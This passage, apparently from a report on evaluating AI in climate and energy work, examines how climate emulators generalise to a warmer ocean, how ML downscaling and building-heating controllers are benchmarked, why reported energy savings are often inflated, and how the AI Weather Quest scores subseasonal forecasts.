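Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) describe a harder test in *AIMIP Phase 1*, the first report of the AI model intercomparison project. Six groups submitted eight emulators, trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each emulator simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024 five times, with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The test period was 2015 to 2024, though one emulator, DLESyM, had trained on data up to mid-2016. The groups also repeated the simulations with the whole ocean surface 2 °C and 4 °C warmer.

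On the historical climate, the emulators did about as well as GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Most had smaller average errors, and most reproduced the effects of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, slightly better. But the models were compared against ERA5, the dataset that the emulators, unlike GFDL-CM4, were trained on. The GFDL-CM4 data also end in 2014, so the comparison covers only the emulators' training years.

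The emulators differed much more after 2014 and above a warmer ocean.

| Emulator | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to an ocean 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Captured well | Land warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | Captured well | Land warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Captured well | General warming, with no extra warming on land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
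| cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

Nobody has observed an ocean 4 °C warmer, so the exact right answer is unknown. But physics-based models and theory both indicate that land should warm more than the sea, and Henn and colleagues call the cooling implausible.

Results from the test decade identified the three emulators that had the largest errors when the ocean was warmer, but did not reveal the missing land warming in the two ArchesWeather models. Results from the training years would have been a worse guide. NVIDIA's cBottle matched the land warming up to 2014 but was 0.85 °C too cold on average over the next ten years.

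Some of the differences may come from how developers handled the inputs. Sea surface temperature has no value on land, so several groups filled the gap with a constant and left it unchanged when they warmed the ocean. DLESyM's developers filled it with values interpolated from the surrounding seas and warmed those too, which may have helped their emulator warm the land. This can't be the whole explanation, because ACE2.1-ERA5 needed no filling and still cooled the land, while the ArchesWeather models used a constant and warmed it.

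Agreement between emulators is also a poor guide to how far to trust them. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured how much five of the AIMIP emulators disagreed about monthly land temperatures. In the training years, the variance between them was 0.73 °C², a third of the variance between five physics-based models, probably because the emulators had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. With the ocean 2 °C warmer, their variance roughly doubled, to 1.42 °C². The emulators' threshold for the hottest 1% of months was also more than 1 °C lower than that of the physics-based models, so planners who relied on them might underestimate the risk of extreme heat.

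Climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, finds the AIMIP result unsurprising, because emulators learn correlations and rely on them continuing to hold. A weather emulator, for example, learns that the current state is a good forecast of the next step. If someone suddenly warms the ocean, the emulator may keep the air much as it was, whereas a physics-based model would warm the air.

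### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because, as Henn and colleagues explain, earlier emulators had misused it as a marker of the date. Its concentration rises steadily, so a value of 363 parts per million corresponds to 1997, and an emulator can learn to produce that year's El Niño weather whenever it receives that value. The rainfall model in Bangladesh that could identify individual dates had a similar advantage on its random split.

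The emulator ACE2-ERA5 reproduces the observed warming of the land. Unlike its AIMIP version, it receives carbon dioxide as an input, and Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) show how much it relied on that input in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*. They ran it 37 times as usual and 37 times with carbon dioxide held constant, using the observed ocean temperatures in every run. The warming on land disappeared when carbon dioxide was held constant.

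Physics-based models, by contrast, simulate 0.90 °C of land warming between 1981 and 2014 when given observed ocean temperatures and all other influences, close to the 0.96 °C in ERA5. With the same ocean temperatures but carbon dioxide and the other influences fixed at pre-industrial levels, they still simulate 0.60 °C, because a warmer ocean heats the air that blows over the land. ACE2-ERA5 had therefore learned something close to the second pair of weights in the invented example.

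Removing carbon dioxide from the inputs takes away this shortcut, but it doesn't ensure that an emulator learns the right relationship. ACE2.1-ERA5, the version without it, produced almost no warming over land. Without carbon dioxide as an input, the AIMIP emulators also can't be used to study how the atmosphere responds to more of it, which is a basic question about climate change.

### Trends without their causes

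Baxter and colleagues examined all eight AIMIP emulators in November 2026, looking for trends that the inputs could not explain. The clearest case is the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, which has cooled since 1979, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. Most of the emulators simulated a cooling stratosphere even though they received neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input.

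The emulators probably learned to associate a warmer ocean with a colder stratosphere, since the two occurred together in the training data. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias: a model attributes the effect of a missing cause to another input that rose at the same time. The resulting trend looks right for 1979 to 2014, but it could be badly wrong in an experiment that warms the ocean without changing carbon dioxide or ozone. ACE2.1-ERA5 was an exception. It produced almost no stratospheric trend, which matched the record less well but was more consistent with its inputs.

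A second test used the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator that repeats about every 28 months. The atmosphere generates this cycle itself, so ocean temperatures don't set its timing. Only cBottle reproduced it. Its winds had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5 in every run from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024.

cBottle generates each snapshot of the atmosphere separately from the date and a map of ocean temperatures. It has no earlier state from which to continue a wind cycle. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had matched each ocean pattern in the training years with the winds that happened to accompany it. But the same emulator had learned something real about land temperature. Once the long-term trend is removed, its year-to-year correlation with ERA5 was 0.78 in the training years and 0.87 in the test years. An emulator can therefore memorise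 one variable and generalise well on another, so a good test result for temperature says little about the winds.

Other trends were in the training data, but the emulators still failed to reproduce them fully. Since 1981, summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe have shifted in a wave-like pattern. Baxter and colleagues' index of this pattern rose by 3.7 metres per second in ERA5, more than in any run of any emulator. The physics-based models also underestimated the rise. Land temperature trends over 34 years ranged far more widely across the emulators, from −0.28 to 1.18 °C, than across the physics-based models, from 0.63 to 1.06 °C.

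Some earlier results are more encouraging. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) finds that ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM capture the main patterns of circulation equally well in training and test periods. In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025), NeuralGCM matches or beats physics-based models on regional temperature trends, though it misses the drying of the south-western United States. NeuralGCM was also among the best models in AIMIP, perhaps because of its physical equations.

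### Attempted remedies

Hiding inputs during training can stop an emulator from depending on a single input. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 randomly chosen inputs out of 44 at each training step and required the emulator to predict every variable from the remaining inputs. They also subtracted the global average surface temperature from all temperature inputs and supplied it separately, which made the warming trend easier to learn.

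With both changes, the emulator's global air temperature still rose 0.18 °C per decade too slowly from 2015 to 2024. Without the masking, the shortfall was 0.28 °C per decade, so masking removed about a third of the error in the trend. Masking also improved the long-term averages of 47 of the 51 output variables, but the total amount of water in the air drifted further from ERA5 during the test decade.

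A more direct remedy is to break the link between ocean temperature and carbon dioxide in the training data. The real world has only one history, in which they rose together, but a physics-based model can simulate others. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, ran nine five-year simulations in which the ocean warmed by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days they set carbon dioxide to a random level between a quarter of a central value and four times that value.

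They trained a new version of Ai2's emulator on a mixture of these random simulations and more ordinary ones, 90 simulated years in total. When the ocean was 4 °C warmer, the emulator's air temperatures differed from the physics-based model's by only 0.22 °C (global RMSE), and the land warmed as it should. An emulator with the same design, trained on just as many years but without the random simulations, was less accurate.

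This is strong evidence that the failures came largely from the training data, and that neural networks can learn the separate effects. But the emulator learned them from a physics-based model, so it inherits that model's errors. Emulators that train only on ERA5 can't use this remedy.

Researchers can also test on climates very different from today's if they treat a physics-based model as the truth, because the right answer is then known. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test*, trained an ocean emulator on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate and tested it on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently across the seasons. Few of the individual temperatures were new, so this was an easier test than global warming.

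The emulator reproduced the pattern of change in the upper ocean but underestimated its size, and it missed the slow changes at depth. Two simpler baselines, which estimated the ocean's state directly from surface conditions, also recovered much of the large-scale pattern near the surface. The baselines missed the changes in the seasonal cycle, so the emulator's predictions of those changes are better evidence that it had learned how the ocean works. Subel and Zanna also found that a lower squared error in the training climate did not guarantee a better response to the new one.

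### From a stand-alone test to a coupled model

In AIMIP the ocean affected the atmosphere but not the other way around, while in a full climate model each affects the other. The same kind of loop arises when researchers replace one part of a physics-based model, such as its treatment of clouds, with a neural network. They give the network correct inputs throughout a stand-alone test, but once they couple it to the model, its errors alter its inputs at the next step.

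Let $e_t$ be the error in temperature at step $t$, $\varepsilon$ the new error that the network adds at each step, and $g$ the factor by which the coupled system magnifies or shrinks an existing error:

$$e_{t+1}=g\,e_t+\varepsilon$$

Suppose that the network adds an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 °C every six hours, and that the existing error is multiplied by $g$ over the same period. If $g=0.99$, the total error levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-g)$, or 1 °C. If $g=1.01$, it passes 100 °C in about four months, although the simulation would crash long before that. A stand-alone test gives the same low error of 0.01 °C in both cases because it starts from the correct state each time, so it doesn't measure $g$.

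Schmidt reports that learned components "sometimes blow up or give nonsense results", and that they do so more often than conventional ones. He adds that models containing them are still mostly experimental.

Coupling can also create conditions that the training data did not contain. An earlier Ai2 emulator, ACE2-SOM, was trained on stable climates with one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. Coupled to a simple ocean, it accurately simulated a stable climate with three times that level, which was absent from its training data. But the training data had paired quadrupled carbon dioxide only with a hot ocean. When Clark and colleagues quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, a standard experiment, the atmosphere reached its final hot state within about 90 days, while the ocean had barely begun to warm. Rainfall initially dropped by about ten times as much as in the physics-based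 model.

The emulator trained on random carbon dioxide levels passed this test, but a longer test revealed another fault. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the stratosphere suddenly dried out in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 °C in about eight years. Clark and colleagues have not found the cause. The first five centuries of that run had no error on this scale.

### Adding local detail to projections

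A global climate model with grid cells more than 100 km wide can't show how a heatwave differs between an Alpine valley and the peaks above it. Adding such detail is called downscaling. The traditional method is to run a regional physics-based model, which takes a lot of computing. A machine-learning model can instead learn how coarse weather maps relate to local conditions, either from past observations or from simulations by a regional model.

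Only simulations can include a warmer future. To find out how much this matters, a task force of CORDEX, an international programme for regional climate projections, set up a benchmark. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 machine-learning configurations from 13 institutions for the Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. The benchmark treated a regional model's simulation as the truth, so the "future" was known. Teams received the inputs for the test years but not the answers, so they could not tune their models to the test.

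Each team trained one version of its model on data from 1961 to 1980 and another on those years plus 2080 to 2099. The table compares their predictions of the change between 1981–2000 and 2041–2060.

| Change to be predicted | Regional model | Trained on the past only | Trained on past and future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year | 2.3 to 2.7 °C hotter, depending on region | Mostly 1.5 to 2.0 °C hotter | Mostly within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the regional model |
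| Wettest day of the year | 7 to 18% wetter, depending on region | Mostly 2 to 8% wetter | About 5 percentage points higher than with the past only, but mostly still too low |

Nearly all the models trained only on the past underestimated the increase in extreme heat, including those with the best overall scores. Their temperature rankings also differed greatly between the historical and future tests, so the best model on past data could easily have been a poor choice for the future. The rankings were much more stable when the training data included future years.

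The second version had twice as many years of training data, which may explain some of its advantage. It also had an easier task, because 2041 to 2060 lies between its two training periods, much as the ClimateBench test pathway lies between lower and higher emissions. The result supports training on simulations of a warmer climate, but it doesn't show that these models work in climates warmer than any they trained on.

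The coarse inputs in these tests were blurred versions of the regional model's own output, so they matched the fine detail perfectly. For real projections, users will supply raw output from global models, each with its own errors. If a global model is always 2 °C too cold over the Alps, a downscaling model trained on its output can learn to add 2 °C. It will then make every projection from an unbiased global model 2 °C too warm there.

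The benchmark's design therefore includes tests on raw output and on a second global model for each region, though the first results cover neither. Rampal and colleagues expect larger errors in real use. In *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (2026), the task force proposes making such tests of extrapolation and transfer standard, along with comparisons against simple baselines. Smaller studies have found that downscaling models can do well with the global model used in training but much worse with another.

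## Energy savings claimed and measured in buildings

Researchers can test a new heating controller in a real building this winter, whereas they can't yet check a climate projection for 2080. Few run such tests, because a test takes money, months of work and the consent of whoever runs the building. A typical claim is that a controller that learns from experience can cut heating energy by about a fifth. The evidence for this claim differs considerably between simulators and occupied houses.

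### Training a controller in a simulated house

In a real house, an untrained reinforcement learning controller could damage the equipment or leave people cold for months while it learned by trial and error, so researchers almost always train it in a simulator first. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. Every 15 minutes, the controller receives the indoor temperature, the time and a weather forecast, and sets how hard the heat pump works. The simulator calculates the new temperature and the electricity used, and returns a reward:

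$$r = -\ell - w\,c$$

Here $\ell$ is the scaled energy use in that step, $c$ is how many degrees the room is outside the comfort range, and $w$ is the weight on comfort. Each controller trained on 1.2 million steps, equivalent to about 34 years in the house.

The comfort weight determines how cold the house may get, so it also determines much of the saving. Liebeskind and colleagues compared 12 weights with a strict version that had to avoid discomfort almost regardless of the energy needed. Changing how the controllers treated comfort changed energy use by 7 to 33%. At the highest of the 12 weights, switching among two learning algorithms and model predictive control changed it by at most 2%. A researcher can therefore report a larger saving by giving comfort less weight.

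Simulators also leave out some practical difficulties. In the Brussels study, the predictive controller received perfect weather forecasts, and the heat pump always followed the controller's commands.

### Estimating what the old controls would have used

Researchers calculate the saving like a skill score, with energy use in place of error:

$$S = 1-\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{old}}}$$

Nobody can measure $E_{\text{old}}$, the energy the building would have used over the same period under the old controller. Two identical buildings side by side would solve the problem, but such sites are nearly nonexistent, according to *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 104 papers. Researchers therefore estimate $E_{\text{old}}$ in one of two ways.

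Some studies simulate the old controller in a computer model of the building, using the weather recorded during the test. The model's errors are often as large as the saving. Suppose a building uses 85 units of energy under the new controller and would have used 100 under the old one, a saving of 15%. The saving appears to be 23% if the model overestimates the old energy use by 10%, and 6% if it underestimates it by the same amount. Researchers also tune these models by hand, and Khabbazi and colleagues warn that the pressure to publish impressive results could unintentionally bias the tuning.

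Others measure the same building under the old controller at another time and correct for the difference in weather. For heating, the simplest correction assumes that daily energy use rises in a straight line as the weather gets colder. Let $T$ be the day's average outdoor temperature, $T_0$ the temperature at which heating stops, and $k$ the extra energy needed for each degree below it:

$$E = k\,(T_0-T)$$

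If both controllers have the same $T_0$, the weather cancels out of the saving:

$$S = 1-\frac{k_{\text{new}}(T_0-T)}{k_{\text{old}}(T_0-T)} = 1-\frac{k_{\text{new}}}{k_{\text{old}}}$$

This corrects only for outdoor temperature. If the household was away more often during the test, the resulting drop in energy use would count as a saving.

### How few tests use real buildings

In 2020, Wang and Hong surveyed 77 studies of reinforcement learning for building control and found that about 11% used real buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues later searched for papers on either reinforcement learning or model predictive control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). Only 4% of the 2,892 papers they found focused on field tests.

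Homes have had the least testing. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found four earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, totaling 43 days. Three lasted three to five days each. The fourth, published in 2025, ran for 30 days in a Swiss demonstration building that had already been used for one of the shorter tests.

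### One house in Indiana

Mulayim and colleagues added a longer test in a detached 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. An electric heat pump warms the house, and a much less efficient electric heater helps on cold days. The team ran a predictive controller and a reinforcement learning controller for about a month each. Every hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a new target temperature.

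The controller did not need a simulator. It first learned to imitate the existing thermostat from a month of old records, then adjusted itself every night using the latest data.

The table compares both controllers with the ordinary thermostat. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Ordinary thermostat | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of usable data | 65 | 23 | 23 |
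| Period | December 2022 to April 2023 | February to March 2023 | January to February 2025 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, corrected for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Energy saved at the same indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7% | 10% | 14% |

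The first row of savings supports the claim of about a fifth, but it includes energy saved by keeping the house cooler. The second row counts only savings from more efficient heating, such as using the backup heater less. On this measure, the learning controller's saving falls by more than half, to slightly below the predictive controller's.

The study's figures also give a rough idea of what turning down the thermostat would have saved. For the ordinary thermostat, the fitted line for daily energy use in kilowatt-hours is

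$$E = 5.09\,(T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{out}}-9.76)$$

On a day that averages 0 °C outside, this calculation gives 51.6 kWh with the house at 19.9 °C and 43.5 kWh at 18.3 °C, the average indoor temperature under the learning controller. The lower temperature alone would therefore save about 16%, without any new controller. For the predictive controller, at 19.1 °C, the same calculation gives a saving of 8%.

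The occupants reported discomfort from the cold three times during the learning controller's month. The first report came on the second day, when the temperature dropped and the controller quickly readjusted. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day.

Some of the difficulties would not have shown up in a simulator. The thermostat accepted targets only in half-degree steps, and it often switched the heating off sooner than the controllers had planned. Sensor and internet service failures interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. In its model of the house, sunshine also came to have a cooling effect. The controller still saved energy, so a controller can be useful even if part of its model is wrong.

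### The thermostat as a baseline

The study describes its baseline as a constant setpoint, with the thermostat set to the same temperature day and night. Both new controllers followed a schedule of 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day. A cheap programmable thermostat can follow the same schedule, so it would have been a stronger baseline. The schedule averages 19.5 °C, and by the fitted line, lowering the house's temperature from 19.9 °C to that average would save about 4% on a 0 °C day.

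The true figure could be smaller. If a simple programmable thermostat raises its target by two degrees at 6 a.m., the heat pump may not keep up and the backup heater may switch on. On a mild day, the learning controller avoided this by warming the house in two stages. Such an improvement would justify a cleverer controller, but showing it requires a test against the programmable thermostat.

The saving from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the baseline in *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control*, a field test from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Reinforcement learning used 66% less HVAC energy than the baseline controls. But Guideline 36, a published set of standard control rules, used 45% less than the same baseline without any machine learning. Reinforcement learning used 38% less energy than Guideline 36, which is still a large saving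 and is the figure someone needs to choose between the two.

### What the wide intervals allow

The interval for the learning controller's savings in Indiana runs from 2.6 to 38.3%, or $26 to $383 a year for a household that spends $1,000 a year on heating. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setup in another house would take about six engineer-days for the learning controller and nine for the predictive one, and that even one day could cost more than $1,000. At $1,000 a day, the learning controller would pay for itself in about 16 years at the top of the interval and 230 years at the bottom. A company could automate much of this work, and the team argues that the cost per home would have to be close to zero.

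The test also can't show which controller saves more. Without an adjustment for the effect of cooler rooms, the predictive controller's saving could be anywhere from 25 percentage points lower to 20 points higher than the learning controller's.

Even these intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats each day as independent, and cold, cloudy days often follow one another. The learning controller also ran two winters after its baseline, so any change in the house or the household's habits between those winters would count as a saving or a loss from the controller. The comparison for the predictive controller is sounder, because the team alternated that controller with the ordinary thermostat during the same winter.

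The intervals for more efficient heating are much narrower, and both are well above zero. This is reasonably good evidence that the controllers ran the equipment better in this house, but it can't show how they would perform in a different house or climate.

### Heat from the room next door

In offices and universities, researchers often control only a few rooms and report the energy saved there. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, show why this can overstate the savings. If a controller lets an empty meeting room cool down, heat flows in from the warmer rooms around it. Those rooms then need more heating, but the researchers don't count the extra energy.

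Suppose that the controller lowers the room by $x$ degrees and the rest of the building stays at its usual temperature. Let $a_{\text{out}}$ be the heat that flows through the room's outside walls for each degree of difference, and $a_{\text{in}}$ the heat that flows through its inside walls. Once the temperatures have settled, the changes in heating are

$$\text{saving in the room} = (a_{\text{out}}+a_{\text{in}})\,x$$

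$$\text{extra heating next door} = a_{\text{in}}\,x$$

$$\text{saving for the building} = a_{\text{out}}\,x$$

The room's apparent saving is therefore $1+a_{\text{in}}/a_{\text{out}}$ times the true saving. A room in the middle of a building has no outside walls, so $a_{\text{out}}$ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real. Khabbazi and Kircher prove a more general version of this result for any number of rooms and for energy prices that change over time.

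One example is a simulated building in West Lafayette during a five-day cold spell in December 2022. The new controller runs a quarter of the floor area. That quarter has equal areas of inside and outside wall, but heat passes through the inside walls twice as easily. The formula therefore predicts an apparent saving three times the true one.

| Part of the building | Cost under old control | Cost in the experiment | Saving |
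|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Everything else | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

A paper that reported only the controlled quarter of the building would give a saving of 18%. The true saving is 6% of that quarter's original cost, or 1.5% of the whole building's original cost.

This is a calculation, and Khabbazi and Kircher say field experiments should still check it. It assumes that the rest of the building stays at its usual temperature and that cost is proportional to heat, so it doesn't cover claims about reducing peak demand. They also give a formula that corrects the savings using room temperatures, but it requires knowing how easily heat passes through each wall, which is hard to estimate.

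By the early 1990s, researchers had noticed that heat from neighbouring rooms could affect tests in part of a building, and in 2002 Braun and colleagues extended a test to a whole building for this reason. Many later researchers did not allow for this heat. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the 2025 review, 46 did not control the whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms.

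Field tests in commercial buildings reported average energy savings of 27% when they covered part of a building and 13% when they covered the whole building. The difference is statistically significant, though the two groups of tests may also differ in other ways. In homes the gap was small, with average savings of 25% for tests on part of a home and 23% for tests on a whole home.

### What remains after stricter checks

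Very short tests can also exaggerate savings, because walls and floors store heat. If a new controller starts with warm walls and lets them cool, it uses less heating during the test, but the old controller has to warm them up again afterwards. If a building needs 40 kWh of heating a day and the walls supply a total of 20 kWh during the test, the apparent saving is 17% over three days but less than 2% over 30 days. In homes, the average reported cost saving was 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones.

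Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 206 tests and removed those with any of these faults. They kept tests on large parts of commercial buildings but dropped those in very small test buildings.

| Reason for removal | Tests removed |
|---|---|
| Compared with a simulated baseline | 54 |
| Controlled a small part of a building, or a very small building | 70 |
| Lasted less than seven days | 13 |
| Did not report enough detail | 16 |
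| **Tests left** | **53** |

The 53 remaining tests come from 30 papers. The other 71% of papers used methods that may give unreliable savings estimates. In the remaining tests, energy savings averaged 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, and energy bills fell by 16% and 13%, respectively. Individual results ranged from a 0.4% increase in energy use to a 60% saving.

These averages give longer tests more weight. If test $i$ lasted $d_i$ days and saved $S_i$, the average is

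$$\bar S = \frac{\sum_i d_i S_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

Two tests from the review show how much the weighting matters. Four Danish houses saved 9.2% on energy costs over 152 days, and a house in Quebec saved 55% over three days. The simple average is 32%, but the weighted average is 10%.

*From theory to practice* (2025), another review in the same journal, reports higher average savings for model predictive control, at 30% for thermal energy and 25% for both electricity use and energy costs. The two reviews cover different sets of tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of poor methods. But anyone quoting "typical savings" can choose between figures that differ by nearly a factor of two.

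The stricter averages may still be too high. The checks don't cover whether the old controls worked well or whether the new controller saved energy by making rooms less comfortable, both of which mattered in Indiana. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings. Researchers may also be less likely to publish tests in which the controller saved nothing.

The savings also leave out the work of installing and maintaining the system. Only 13 of the 104 papers discussed the cost of this work or the difficulties of deployment. One team needed 239 person-days to set up a predictive controller in an office building, though some of that work would not need repeating elsewhere.

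Kircher co-wrote the review, the Indiana study and the paper on heat flow, so much of this criticism comes from one circle of researchers. They have run 21 field studies and want companies to adopt the technology, so they are unlikely to exaggerate its problems. It would still be useful for an independent group to repeat the checks, and the review's data are public.

### From test buildings to the whole sector

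To estimate savings for a country or the world, analysts in effect multiply three numbers:

$$\text{total saving} = \text{energy use}\times\text{share of buildings that adopt}\times\text{average saving}$$

Field tests can inform only the last of these, and any error in it carries over in full to the total.

Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues are running a competition to build a controller that works in buildings it was not trained on (*The Smart Buildings Challenge*, 2026). Entrants train their controllers on six simulated buildings, and the organisers score them on six others in different climates. Trials at real sites follow only after the contest. The organisers say that a controller that cut building emissions by 5% could lower total US emissions by roughly 1%.

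Commercial buildings produce 17% of US emissions, so a controller that cut emissions by 5% in every commercial building would lower the national total by 0.85%. HVAC accounts for 40 to 60% of these buildings' energy use. If emissions are proportional to energy use, a 5% cut would require HVAC energy to fall by 8 to 12.5%. This is plausible because the stricter field tests found an average HVAC saving of 15%. Universal adoption is much harder to believe, given how much work each building has needed so far.

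The best-known global estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose *Energy and AI* (2025) describes its approach to AI's possible effect on emissions as exploratory. According to RiEnergia, scaling up existing AI measures in buildings could save around 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide, about as much as Australia and New Zealand generate in a year. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the report, attributes this saving to better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Across all sectors, the IEA estimated that broad use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by an amount equal to about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, as Axios reported in *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

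These figures describe what could happen if adoption were widespread, not forecasts. In *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, the IEA acknowledges that many of the benefits are "challenging to quantify at a broader sectoral level", beyond individual case studies. Companies that sell AI or building controls, including Google, Microsoft and Schneider Electric, contributed to the 2025 report. Their involvement is a good reason to check the estimate against independent measurements, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

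There are few independent measurements of energy savings in buildings. The 53 tests that passed the stricter checks are a very small basis for a global figure, and the 104 papers in the review come mostly from North America and Europe. Only 12 are from Asia, which has more than half the world's people, and one each is from Africa and South America.

If a hypothetical estimate of 300 TWh in savings relied on the 27% average from tests on parts of commercial buildings, using the 13% average for whole buildings instead would reduce it to about 144 TWh.

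The IEA's estimates of AI's own electricity use are better supported than the 300 TWh saving in buildings, because data centres are already using the power. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA puts their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and expects it to reach about 950 TWh in 2030. The saving depends on installations that mostly don't exist yet, and Eco-Business, in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, reports that a lack of policy support is one obstacle to adoption.

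## AI forecasts judged in real time and by outsiders

Weather forecasters can test a new method in the real world far more easily than building engineers can, because anyone can issue a forecast today and compare it with next week's weather. Several AI models have now been tested this way, sometimes by people who had no part in building them.

### What a forecast made in advance rules out

A team that has to submit its forecast before the event can't train its model on the outcome. It also can't use an unpublished weather run or later revisions to a power record. The early deadline therefore prevents most of the leaks in energy forecasting tests without anyone having to look for them. If the organiser also fixes the dates and places and scores every submission, the team can't drop the weeks when its model did badly.

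Advance submission doesn't prevent a weak baseline, or a score that suits one kind of model. It also doesn't prevent luck. Suppose that $N$ models have no skill and that each has a probability $q$ of beating the baseline over a season by chance. If their results are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With 60 models and a $q$ of 5%, the probability that at least one succeeds is 95%, and about three succeed on average. The probability that any of the 60 succeeds two seasons in a row is 14%, so a repeated success is much better evidence than a single one. In practice, many entrants train on the same data and use similar designs, so several can be lucky in the same season.

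### Three and four weeks ahead

The AI Weather Quest, an international competition that ECMWF has run since August 2025, applies these rules to forecasts three or four weeks ahead. These are some of the hardest forecasts in meteorology, because the current state of the atmosphere is of little help that far ahead and slower influences such as ocean temperatures help only somewhat. The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, endorses the competition.

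According to ECMWF, teams submit global forecasts of near-surface temperature, sea-level pressure and precipitation every week. The forecasts cover days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32 on a 1.5-degree grid (about 170 km at the equator). For every place, teams assign probabilities to five bands (quintiles), each containing a fifth of the values from past years.

The organisers score these probabilities with the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). Let $p_j$ be the forecast probability of band $j$, counted from the lowest. Let $F_k=p_1+\dots+p_k$ be the probability of band $k$ or lower, and let $O_k$ be 1 if the outcome fell in band $k$ or lower and 0 if it did not. In its standard form, the score is

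$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k-O_k)^2\qquad\qquad \text{RPSS}=1-\frac{\overline{\text{RPS}}_{\text{forecast}}}{\overline{\text{RPS}}_{\text{climatology}}}$$

The bars show averages over many forecasts. Climatology assigns each band a 20% probability. The score adds up the probabilities from band to band, so it penalizes a forecast less for missing by one band than by four.

Suppose a team expects a warm week and gives the five bands 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. If the week falls in the warmest band, the forecast's RPS is 0.765 and climatology's is 1.2, which gives a skill score of 0.36. If it falls in the coldest band, the forecast's RPS is 1.765 and the skill score is −0.47. A team that issued such forecasts without any information would have an average skill score of −0.08. If it put 100% on a single extreme band every week, its average would be −1.5. Many models therefore score below climatology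 simply because they are too confident.

### Who beat climatology

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams had entered 74 models by March 2026. At least 25 teams took part every week. About half of the models for which teams submitted complete forecasts were purely data-driven, meaning they used no live output from a physics-based model. Most of the others corrected physics-based forecasts (post-processing) or combined them with past observations, and teams gave no description of the remaining few.

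| | September–November 2025 | December 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 35 | 37 |
| Models | 60 | 66 |
| Models eligible for a full-season score | 13 | 18 |
| Models that beat climatology at both ranges | 5 | 7 |

The first three rows come from Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*. ECMWF's two accounts disagree on how many models were eligible, with Talib and colleagues counting 39 over the two seasons. If the smaller counts are right and cover the same models as the last row, the share that beat climatology barely changed, going from 38% to 39%.

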